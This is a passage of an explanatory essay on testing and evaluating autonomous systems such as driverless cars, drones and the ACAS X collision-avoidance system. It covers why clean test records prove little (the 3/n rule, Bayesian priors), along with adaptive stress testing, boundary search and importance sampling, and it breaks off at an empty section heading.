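# Testing autonomous systems: why observed performance is not enough to judge their decisions

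## What testers must find out about an autonomous decision

An autonomous system is a machine that interprets its surroundings and chooses its own actions within a task, without continuous human control. Examples include driverless cars and some military drones, undersea vehicles and software agents. Before such a machine is fielded (put into real use), someone has to judge whether it will behave acceptably. Engineers call this work test and evaluation. They measure what the system does (the test) and use the measurements to judge it (the evaluation).

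Testers can judge most equipment fairly directly from measurements. A truck that hauls its rated load up a test slope two hundred times will very probably haul it up a similar slope tomorrow. Autonomous systems are harder to judge this way. Suppose a driverless delivery vehicle finishes its trials without a mistake. On its first day in service, it meets a mattress in the road at dusk, in rain, with a cyclist alongside, a combination that never came up in the trials. Testers must work out what, if anything, the trials show about the decision the vehicle makes next.

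The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, studied this problem for the Pentagon office in charge of developmental testing. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) concluded that testers will have to do more than watch a system perform. They will also have to see how the system makes decisions, and examine its algorithms, its training data and the plan for using it. The researchers thought this especially true of systems that work in teams with people.

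### The judgement that operators used to supply

Defence programmes test equipment in two ways. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its design, mostly by measuring physical quantities such as speed, acceleration or response time, and use the results to improve it. In operational testing, evaluators judge whether the system is effective in its job and suitable for the people and conditions it will meet. This judgement is qualitative, even when it draws on many measurements.

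A system can meet its design and still fail its users if the design leaves something out, as designs for autonomous behaviour nearly always do. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else in its workspace. Engineers who write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool" have contradicted themselves. If they list the forbidden objects instead, the list will miss any new object that later enters the workspace.

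With ordinary equipment, a trained operator can handle situations that the specification and tests didn't cover. A truck driver who has never seen a mattress in the road still knows to slow down and look for a way around it, even though nobody specified or tested the truck for that situation. Operators also use equipment in ways its designers didn't intend. Aircrews learned to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings and other static targets. If an autonomous system is to adapt to a new use like this, someone has to show by testing that it can. According to the Department of Defense, removing the operator removes an independent layer of safety. It also moves responsibility from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

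Sparrow and colleagues add two hazards that are milder or absent with human operators. Machines with the same design and training are likely to make the same mistakes, so a whole fleet could fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. Some machine decisions may also happen too fast, or too far from any supervisor, for a person to catch.

### Inside a single decision

IDA divides a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and selection. The vehicle's cameras and radar produce only pixel values and echoes. Perception establishes whether these readings indicate an object, how many objects there are, what kind they are and where they lie in relation to the lane. Reasoning works out what this implies, for instance that a mattress in the lane will stay put and that a cyclist will probably swerve to avoid it. Selection is the choice of response, such as braking, steering around the mattress,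 slowing down or calling on a human.

The researchers prefer "selection" to "decision" for the last stage because the machine makes decisions in every stage. A person would say she simply saw a mattress, but a machine's designers have to build every step from raw voltages to the label "mattress", either by writing explicit instructions or by training a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples. IDA uses the stages as an aid to explanation and concedes that they do not always separate cleanly in people or in some kinds of AI. The Department of Defense uses a similar four-phase scheme (observe, orient, decide, act) and warns that noise or delay in one phase can escalate through the rest.

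Every stage uses a world model, the system's stored description of itself and its surroundings. The delivery vehicle's model might include its own speed and a stationary object forty metres ahead, classed as probably soft debris. Designers decide in advance what kinds of fact the model can hold, and those decisions build in assumptions that the machine cannot revise while it is running. Testers would like to compare the model with ground truth, the actual conditions on the road, but they have to translate it first because a machine's world model seldom resembles the picture a human would form. A model that is good enough for one mission may also be inadequate for another.

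Outward behaviour reveals little of this. If the vehicle drives into the mattress, its sensors may have missed it, its perception may have labelled it a plastic bag, or its reasoning may have predicted that it would blow clear. Those stages may also have all worked correctly, and the vehicle still chose badly. Good behaviour is ambiguous too. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical vision component that triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. A vehicle with this component would stop correctly at every stop sign on the test track.

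The last concept is the state space, the set of all combinations of inputs, memory, mission and surroundings in which the system could find itself. Differences in rain, sun angle, road surface, other traffic and the behaviour of bystanders multiply the number of combinations, as do an enemy's actions for military systems. The Department of Defense puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios in the billions to trillions. Because memory is also part of the state, the same vehicle might treat the same mattress differently on two evenings if its world model held different information.

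### IDA's argument

The reasoning of Sparrow and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Nobody can test the whole state space of an advanced autonomous system. Its software feeds results back into itself, processes many things in parallel and depends on training data, so that even listing the possible states is hopeless.
2. Sampling does not rescue the tester. A valid sample requires some knowledge of how often each combination will occur in service, and for autonomous systems that knowledge is likely to be missing, even with no adversary arranging awkward cases. The system's responses are also highly nonlinear: a small change of input can flip the decision. Standard statistical methods for spacing out test points therefore cannot guarantee adequate coverage.
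3. It follows that mission results and black-box tests, which take in only inputs and outward behaviour, cannot by themselves verify that the system decides dependably.
4. Testers therefore need diagnosis, which means finding the part of the decision process, or of its design, that caused a behaviour. Developers need it to know what to repair, and evaluators need it before they can have confidence in the machine.
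5. Diagnosis requires instrumentation: sensors, logs and analysis tools that record what happens inside the system during a test. It also requires an account of what sound perception and reasoning look like from the inside.
6. Some causes lie in how people built the system or mean to use it. Testers need process evidence about the algorithms, the training data, the development record and the concept of operations, which is the plan for how, where and by whom the system is used, including who does what between human and machine. They then assemble all the evidence into a structured argument for the system's dependability.

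The difficulty of sampling the state space fairly matters more here than its size. Pollsters never question a whole electorate, and a huge state space would matter much less if testers could draw from it fairly. The number of trials a fair sample would need can be calculated, and it is discouragingly large. This suggests that the argument is weaker where an operator can measure the range of conditions a system will meet. For example, a shuttle's record on one fixed route, at low speed and in daylight, is good evidence of how it will perform on that route next week. The argument is strongest for machines that go to new places or face opponents.

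The shortcomings of black-box tests do not prove that examining a system's internal workings will succeed. Sparrow and colleagues claim only that machine decisions can "in principle" be diagnosed, and they list the instruments needed to do so among the open problems. Seven years later, the Department of Defense still described such instrumentation as an emerging solution that lacked tools and resources, and cautioned that for AI components it may not yield an understandable explanation.

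*Trustworthy Autonomy*, an IDA study by Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), argues that testers who know what drives a system's decisions can make inferences about scenarios they have not tried, which a black box prevents. If they have established that the delivery vehicle brakes only for objects taller than its bumper, for example, they can predict trouble with a ladder lying flat without putting one on the track. The study also holds that the essence of testing is unchanged. Testers still identify the tasks, the measurable outcomes and the conditions likely to affect them, then choose test points that support conclusions across those conditions. In the study's view, autonomy changes how well the standard techniques carry out each step. A practical obstacle is that a system can be transparent to its manufacturer but a black box to the government's testers, because the manufacturer treats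 the software as proprietary. This had already happened with several systems by 2020.

IDA's proposal resembles white-box testing, in which software engineers read a program's internal structure so they can test more of it, but its purpose is different. Sparrow and colleagues expect exhaustive coverage to remain out of reach, so they want visibility as a basis for judgement where coverage is incomplete. They cite munitions as a precedent. The military fields systems containing explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in ten million, rates that nobody could establish by trials. This shows that institutions do accept analysis in place of trials, but it is less clear that the precedent applies to autonomous systems, since IDA itself finds no general theory that would let engineers predict which inputs will cause unexpected behaviour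 in them.

### Where ordinary testing still works

Traditional testing is enough for some machines that make choices. Anti-lock brakes, for example, decide whether to pump by comparing an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold. Perception, reasoning and selection are each simple and one-dimensional, and the state space is small. IDA puts smart cruise control and hands-free parking, as they stood in 2018, in the same group. As manufacturers add sensors and let the software combine their readings to control steering, acceleration and braking together, the number of dimensions grows until exhaustive testing is no longer feasible.

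IDA does not say where that point lies, and programme managers cannot be relied on to say when they have passed it. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes to identify themselves if they involved AI. Porter and colleagues report that none replied, although the centre itself counted several hundred. Budgets or politics may partly explain why.

### Faults, trade-offs and limits

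When testers find a shortfall, they must work out what kind it is. IDA distinguishes faults that better design or implementation can fix, trade-offs in which improving one thing makes another worse, and limits that users must tolerate. Its example is a Doppler radar looking for targets on the ground. The radar separates moving objects from a still background by measuring the shift in frequency that motion produces in an echo.

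Fast-moving targets stand out on radar. If the radar misses them, it is not working as designed, and engineers should be able to fix it without making its performance worse in other ways.

Even a radar that is working perfectly has difficulty with slow targets. Wind moves the background, and strong echoes from large objects leak into the signal, causing false alarms. An engineer can raise the threshold of motion at which the radar reports a target, which reduces false alarms but also loses some true detections. Since no setting eliminates both missed targets and false alarms, somebody has to decide which mixture of the two the users would prefer.

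A stationary target may look exactly like something in the background, even to a high-resolution imaging radar. It may be impossible to design a system that finds the target against certain backgrounds, given the sensor and the platform's limits on size, weight and power. Engineers who don't recognise this can spend years trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

The same radar thus provides examples of all the cases, and the engineer can use physics to tell which one she is facing. No such theory exists for many autonomous systems. When the delivery vehicle fails to detect a mattress at dusk, the cause might be a coding error, a detection threshold set high to avoid needless braking, or a camera that cannot resolve grey fabric on wet asphalt. Each cause needs a different remedy, but all three produce the same mission score.

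Sparrow and colleagues saw the pattern in two crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, ran into stationary fire engines. According to the press reports they relied on while the official investigations were unfinished, the radar gave so many false alarms for stationary objects that the designers had the system ignore such objects and left drivers to avoid them. If that account was right, the cars probably behaved as intended, and a search for a bug would have found nothing. Safety would then depend on better sensing and on giving drivers a role they could keep up, since people are poor at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do.

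One objection is that society licenses people on their performance, without inspecting their brains, so it may license machines in the same way. On this view, a long enough record of good results in the tasks and conditions that matter is sufficient evidence.

The Department of Defense recommends certifying autonomous systems task by task, much as human operators qualify in stages. Porter and colleagues at IDA would treat machines that are hard to certify like medical residents, who begin with the least risky work under supervision. Both approaches still require testers to examine how a system makes its decisions. A driving examiner can assume that a candidate who parks neatly can also tell a child from a plastic bag, but testers have to check whether a machine can.

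## How much a record of successful tests can prove

Anyone who would license a machine on its results alone must decide how long the test record has to be. In the best case, where the record contains no failures, a short calculation gives the required length, which depends on how rare failures need to be.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a vehicle has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the result of one trial has no influence on the next. The probability that it passes one trial is 1 − p, and the probability that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers then ask which values of p a clean record makes implausible. By convention they reject any value that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the largest value they cannot reject satisfies

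(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails no more than about once in a hundred trials. This means that a vehicle with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the record, not that this vehicle has a 95% probability of meeting the claim.

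The rule applies to hours and miles as well as trials. It also gives the failure-free record a tester needs, which is three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate. ISO 21448, a standard on road-vehicle hazards that arise without any component breaking, uses the same formula to set the length of road tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the distance as −ln(α) divided by the target rate, where α is the accepted chance of passing a vehicle whose failure rate exceeds the target. When α is 5%, −ln(α) is about 3.

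The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Testers would need three billion failure-free hours to show this, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that just met this requirement would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

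Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation for American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They put road deaths in 2013 at 32,719 over nearly three trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance autonomous cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far, and doing so without a death would show only that they were no worse than human drivers.

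Showing an improvement over human drivers takes many more miles. RAND estimated that it would take about five billion to show a fatality rate 20% lower. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this and similar estimates for using the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, because the derivation above does not use that distribution.

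Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. If 20 factors, such as rainfall, sun angle and the speed of the nearest cyclist, have only five levels each, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. A simulator running a million combinations per second would need about three years to test them all. Adding one more factor would increase that to 15 years, and adding two would increase it to 75. The choice of five levels is also arbitrary, since most of these quantities vary continuously.

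The 3/n rule, however, does not depend on the number of combinations. A tester who could sample fairly from all 95 trillion would need only 3,000 trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below one in a thousand. But when the failures that matter are very rare, even fair sampling requires too many trials to be practical.

### Attempts to get round the rule

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993, Butler and Finelli examined the available ways around it for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure in ten billion hours.

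Testing many copies at once would shorten the wait, but even with 10,000 copies running continuously, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for a single failure. One failure is far too few for a good estimate. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Engineers can also repair each bug as it appears and use the improvement to predict later failure rates. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. Finding the twenty-third bug would require running the program for about 340,000 years, because each bug causes failures less often than the one before.

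Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times the expected wait.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail on the same input.

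Small amounts of this dependence are easy to miss. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. If engineers took that as proof of independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300, according to Butler and Finelli's figures.

Littlewood and Strigini also approached the question as Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. They concluded that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, a failure within the next 1,000 is as likely as not. If she wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, she must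 either watch for a billion hours or begin with strong and well-founded beliefs about the program.

### What the rule takes for granted

These calculations all assume that the tests match the operational profile, which is software engineers' term for the relative frequency of different inputs in actual use. Suppose the delivery vehicle fails once in every 10,000 miles on wet roads at dusk and never fails elsewhere. If wet dusk makes up 0.1% of the test miles, the vehicle will fail about once in ten million test miles and will probably complete three million without a failure. Its testers would then claim at most one failure per million miles. But if wet dusk makes up 10% of the miles in service, the vehicle will fail about once in 100,000 miles, ten times the claimed maximum rate.

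ISO 21448 requires the tests to sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown, for example through the choice of routes. It is hard to see how a tester could confirm that the tests cover scenarios nobody knows about. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict how reliable a program would be in another. Sparrow and colleagues at IDA make much the same point about autonomous systems.

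The trials must also be independent, so ten decisions that a vehicle makes in one second about the same cyclist do not count as ten separate tests. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) model successive decisions by a vehicle's safety monitor as independent, but they accept that this is an approximation at best.

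An adversary can make the failure rate estimated from tests an even less reliable guide. Suppose a drone misreads one in a million randomly drawn scenes. If an opponent discovers, for example, that a certain pattern painted on a roof fools the drone, they can paint it on every roof. The drone's failure rate over those roofs will then be close to 100%, even though the testers correctly measured the average over random scenes. A commander can therefore learn much more from the test record about how the drone copes with weather than about how it copes with someone looking for its mistakes.

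*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows testing to support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Taken strictly, this condition resets n to zero with every update, which is a problem for any developer still improving a product. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the harm a bad repair can do has no upper limit, even if the repair changes very little, and that engineers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the software for a long time afterwards. They also cite evidence that some large systems reach a stage at which another repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

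A developer can fairly add together the miles driven by every vehicle with the same software, and fleets could hardly reach hundreds of millions of miles any other way. But a thousand vehicles that spend one dry summer in one city have been tested only in that summer's conditions. The average crash rate also doesn't show whether failures are spread out or clustered. One fleet might have a fatal crash every 100 million miles, while another might drive five billion miles without any and then have fifty on the first morning of black ice. Both fleets have the same average, but a tester who stopped counting the day before the ice would have recorded no fatal crashes in the second.

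### Targets that testing can reach

Many systems do not need to be as reliable as an airliner's controls. The US had 77 reported traffic injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a tester would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that a vehicle's rate was no higher. The tester could infer little about deaths from this, though, unless the proportion of severe crashes was the same for the vehicle as for human drivers.

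A farm vehicle in a fenced field might reasonably have a target of one failure per thousand miles, which takes about 3,000 miles without a failure to show. Sometimes designers can make the target less demanding. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support the claim that the software fails no more than once in 10,000.

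Testers can reach even very strict targets if a system acts rarely and each test runs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if software receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days. For software that receives ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, they would need over a million years. Driverless cars also process sensor data continuously, so this exception is of little help in testing them. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

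### Starting from prior evidence

The 3/n rule does not use what the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian methods use this knowledge, but they normally require her to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. She may have good grounds for one or two of these probabilities but not for the rest. When the record contains few or no failures, the unsupported probabilities can determine the result.

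Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as a confidence θ that the vehicle's failure rate is no higher than the engineers' goal, ε. The method then uses whichever prior beliefs consistent with that statement lead to the least confidence after the test results are taken into account.

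Suppose she wants to claim a failure rate no higher than p, a looser limit than ε. For a clean record, the worst case is that a good vehicle only just meets the goal, and a bad one is only just worse than p, where it is hardest to detect. After n clean miles her confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the researchers' example, the engineers aimed for a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. She wants to be 95% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. Her odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the driving must roughly double them. That takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the classical rule. If she started only 10% confident, the driving would have to multiply her odds by 171, and she would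 need 476 million miles.

The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior confidence. An assessor who is 90% sure, before any road test, that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver has already accepted most of what the test was meant to establish. Zhao and colleagues suggest that she might base this belief on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle. The subsystem would be built without machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional means. This is reasonable if the subsystem catches the dangerous errors.

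The developer's past successes are weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its attempts, an observer with no other information should still allow a one in twelve chance that the next product will fall short. Establishing each of those ten successes would also have required an enormous record of its own.

When failures occur, the method can require much more testing than the classical method. In another example by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor with the same 90% prior confidence wants to claim, after 43 deaths, that the fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. She needs about 79 billion miles of driving, compared with about five billion under the classical method. Even a record with no failures cannot support a claim stricter than the engineers' original goal, because the assessor has stated no belief that favours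 such a claim.

The researchers also calculated how much more driving is needed after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, she needs no more driving. If she is 99% sure, she needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% she needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The new version can need more because she began the old version's assessment with 90% confidence that it met the engineers' goal, but has assumed only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

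### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has examined what the records contain as well as their length. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether to override a vehicle's planned action. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a coarse log might record a failure without recording which kind it was. In their example, the monitor builds up a clean record long enough for 95% confidence and then fails once.

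An assessor who doesn't know what type of failure occurred can regain confidence in the monitor after a finite number of further successes. An assessor who has the same limited prior beliefs but knows the type may never regain it. She has not ruled out that a good monitor never makes that kind of error, and if so, a single instance shows that this monitor is bad. If she can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error, even in a good monitor, a finite record is enough again. A less detailed log can therefore leave an assessor more confident. The researchers used illustrative numbers that were not calibrated to vehicle accidents, but the result shows that it is risky to assume missing detail is harmless.

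Developers increasingly choose difficult scenarios deliberately instead of waiting to meet them on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that this practice has no accepted rule for when to stop and gives no estimate of the remaining risk. A search for hard cases may find bugs that would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, while ordinary driving finds those that cause one every five years. Fixing a few bugs that cause frequent failures could improve safety more than fixing many that rarely cause one. The researchers propose weighting each scenario by how often it occurs in service, which would turn the results into a failure rate but again requires the operational profile. In their models, neither scenario-based testing nor ordinary driving is better in all conditions.

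### What the mathematics rules out

A clean record by itself cannot show that a system's failure rate is much lower than three divided by the record's length. This limit is no reason to think that the system is unsafe. A vehicle with ten million clean miles may already be better than any human driver, even though its makers cannot yet show this from the miles alone. They can release it in stages, so that few people are exposed to it while the record is short.

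The strength of IDA's case against relying on black-box tests therefore depends on how rare failures must be and how well testers know the conditions the system will operate in. An assessor who wants to claim more than the test record supports needs other evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining test results with evidence from good design practice, experience with similar products, formal proof and redundancy would only slightly raise the level of reliability engineers could demonstrate. Anyone who examines a system's internal workings still has to say how much the findings should change an assessor's confidence. Salako and Muhammad point to formal procedures for getting experts to express such judgements as probabilities, which US nuclear risk assessments have used. These procedures make a judgement easier to inspect and less prone to bias, but they are not meant to produce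 an objectively correct number.

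## Searching simulations for failures and proving properties of components

Testers who draw simulated situations at random use nearly all their computing time on runs without failures. A search uses the result of each run to choose the next one, so it can reach a rare failure in far fewer runs. But a search does not run situations in proportion to how often they occur in service, so the share of its runs that fail does not estimate how often the system would fail in service.

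Much of this work happens in simulators because real-world trials during development can be too dangerous and autonomous systems are often too complex for mathematical proof (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). The end of this section covers some small components that are simple enough to prove properties of.

### Adaptive stress testing

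A tester can cause almost any simulated car to crash by making an oncoming vehicle swerve into its lane at the last moment. Engineers learn little from such a crash, so Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for the most likely path to a failure.

Their method adds an adversary, a program that controls the uncertain parts of the simulation, such as the wind or the other road users. At each time step the adversary chooses a disturbance, the simulator moves forward, and the adversary receives a reward. Over many runs it learns which choices earn the most, which is the technique known as reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the point the run has reached:

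- Before the end of the run, each step earns log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s.
- A run that ends in a failure earns a fixed bonus.
- A run that ends without a failure earns −d, where d measures how far the system was from failing, such as the closest distance between two aircraft.

The logarithm of a probability is negative and falls as the event becomes less likely, so each improbable disturbance lowers the adversary's score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is also the most probable one. Suppose the delivery vehicle hits a cyclist after three disturbances, each with a one in ten chance given what came before. Together they score 3 × ln 0.1, or about −6.9. A single one-in-a-million swerve with the same result scores about −13.8. The first path scores higher because it is a thousand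 times more likely. Before any run has failed, the miss distance d guides the search by measuring how close each run came to a failure.

Lee and colleagues tried this on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS, and supplied prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state the testers could not see. The adversary therefore chose only seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, the adversary could return to a promising moment by replaying the encounter from the beginning, then try different seeds from there.

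### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues counted a failure when two aircraft had a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters, with the same computing time on the same laptop, found none.

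The 18% is not a failure rate, because the researchers started with aircraft already on dangerous courses and the adversary was designed to make each encounter more dangerous. In a separate set of 75 million simulated encounters, about 0.036% ended in a near mid-air collision with ACAS X, 17% fewer than with TCAS.

In one of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond to the first warning. The pilot then began to climb, as instructed, from below the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed its advice, but the response delay left too little time. Another failure required three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, assigning one to climb and the other to descend. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and flew at the same vertical rate, so they closed on one another without gaining vertical separation.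 The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the adversary for making one fail while the other stayed safe. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 near mid-air collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Some of the 28 arose because ACAS X warns later, which is a trade-off in IDA's terms. Later warnings mean fewer needless ones but leave less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

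The researchers worked out these explanations by sorting the encounters by hand, because the search outputs only a sequence of events that ends badly. Most encounters had several contributing causes.

In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no failures. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether those encounters were safe or the search missed a failure. The 3/n rule does not apply, because the adversary's runs are not independent draws from normal traffic. Finding no failures is some reassurance if the same search, with the same effort, has found known faults in similar systems. Without that check, it is hard to say how much reassurance the result gives.

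### Where the outcome flips

Testers learn very little from trials in conditions where a vehicle always succeeds or always fails. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to look for performance boundaries, where a small change in the situation changes the outcome. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as a way to find these boundaries with as few simulations as possible.

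*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes an undersea vehicle that must reach a waypoint and return before its fuel runs out. The vehicle collides when one obstacle is at a horizontal coordinate of 0.80. When the obstacle is at 0.79, the vehicle has room to avoid it, but calculates that going around would take too much fuel and turns back.

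RAPT finds such places as follows.

1. The engineer lists the factors to vary, such as obstacle positions and currents, and the scores that matter, such as reaching the waypoint and avoiding collisions.
2. RAPT runs some simulations and fits a surrogate model, a statistical estimate of the scores at points it has not yet run.
3. It runs the next simulations where the surrogate predicts sharp changes, while keeping some distance from points it has already tried.
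4. It groups the finished runs by outcome and pairs neighbouring runs whose outcomes differ.

Each pair gives the engineer two nearly identical situations with different results, which is a good start on diagnosis. Test ranges can afford only a few live trials, and the pairs also give them a short list of those worth running.

In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) compared an earlier version of RAPT with Latin hypercube sampling, a standard method that spreads test points evenly along each factor. On artificial problems with known boundaries, RAPT covered nearly the whole boundary in less than half as many runs. But going from two factors to three greatly increased the number of runs needed, and the researchers acknowledge that their search does not eliminate this exponential growth.

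A search guided by a surrogate can miss a small, isolated region of failure. If a vehicle fails only within a tenth of the range of each of six factors, that region takes up one millionth of the space, and a thousand evenly scattered runs would have about a one in a thousand chance of landing in it. If the outcomes around the region are uniformly good, they give the surrogate no basis for directing later runs there.

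Randomness also makes the boundaries less distinct. In the 2019 work, the undersea vehicle's estimate of its position drifted, and three runs of the same scenario gave three different results. With enough drift, RAPT classified the entire space as boundary. Mullins and colleagues avoided this by grouping runs on continuous measurements, such as the distance to the waypoint, instead of on success or failure. The new boundaries stayed in the same place even when the vehicle drifted so badly that it always missed its target.

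In the researchers' example, two runs on either side of a success-or-failure boundary followed much the same course, except that one clipped a forbidden area. Two runs on either side of the new boundary differed in when the vehicle decided to head home. Testers interested in the quality of decisions want the second kind of boundary, and they can find it from outward behaviour alone if they measure the right things.

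### Recovering a failure rate

Importance sampling gives testers some of the speed of a search and still lets them estimate a failure rate, as long as they track how much they have distorted the traffic. If an event x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the simulator, each crash that follows x counts as p(x) ÷ q(x) of a crash.

Suppose other drivers cut in sharply in one of every 10,000 real encounters, and the tester raises this to one in ten. Cut-ins are then 1,000 times as common as in reality, so each crash after one counts as a thousandth of a crash. If half the cut-ins end in a crash, 5% of test encounters do, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of one in 20,000. The tester can expect to see 100 crashes in 2,000 encounters rather than two million.

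The hard part is choosing which manoeuvres to make more common, and when. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding vehicles to make that choice. Reinforcement learning normally struggles with driving because almost every moment is uneventful and offers nothing to learn from, so the team cut those moments out of the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would allow. That speed-up would reduce the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation to between 2,750 and 275,000.

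The weights are only as accurate as p(x), though, which is again the operational profile, here estimated from recorded driving. If the recordings understate how often drivers cut in, the estimated crash rate will be too low by the same factor. An event the traffic model leaves out, such as a mattress in the road, contributes nothing to the estimate.

In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) add that the tester must still run some obviously safe cases, or the estimate becomes biased. They also point out that neither a list of failures nor a failure rate identifies the conditions in which a system is safe. They instead map the set of states in which the vehicle will almost certainly remain safe. The number of collision-free runs needed to support such a map follows the 3/n rule.

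### Tasks that no system could do

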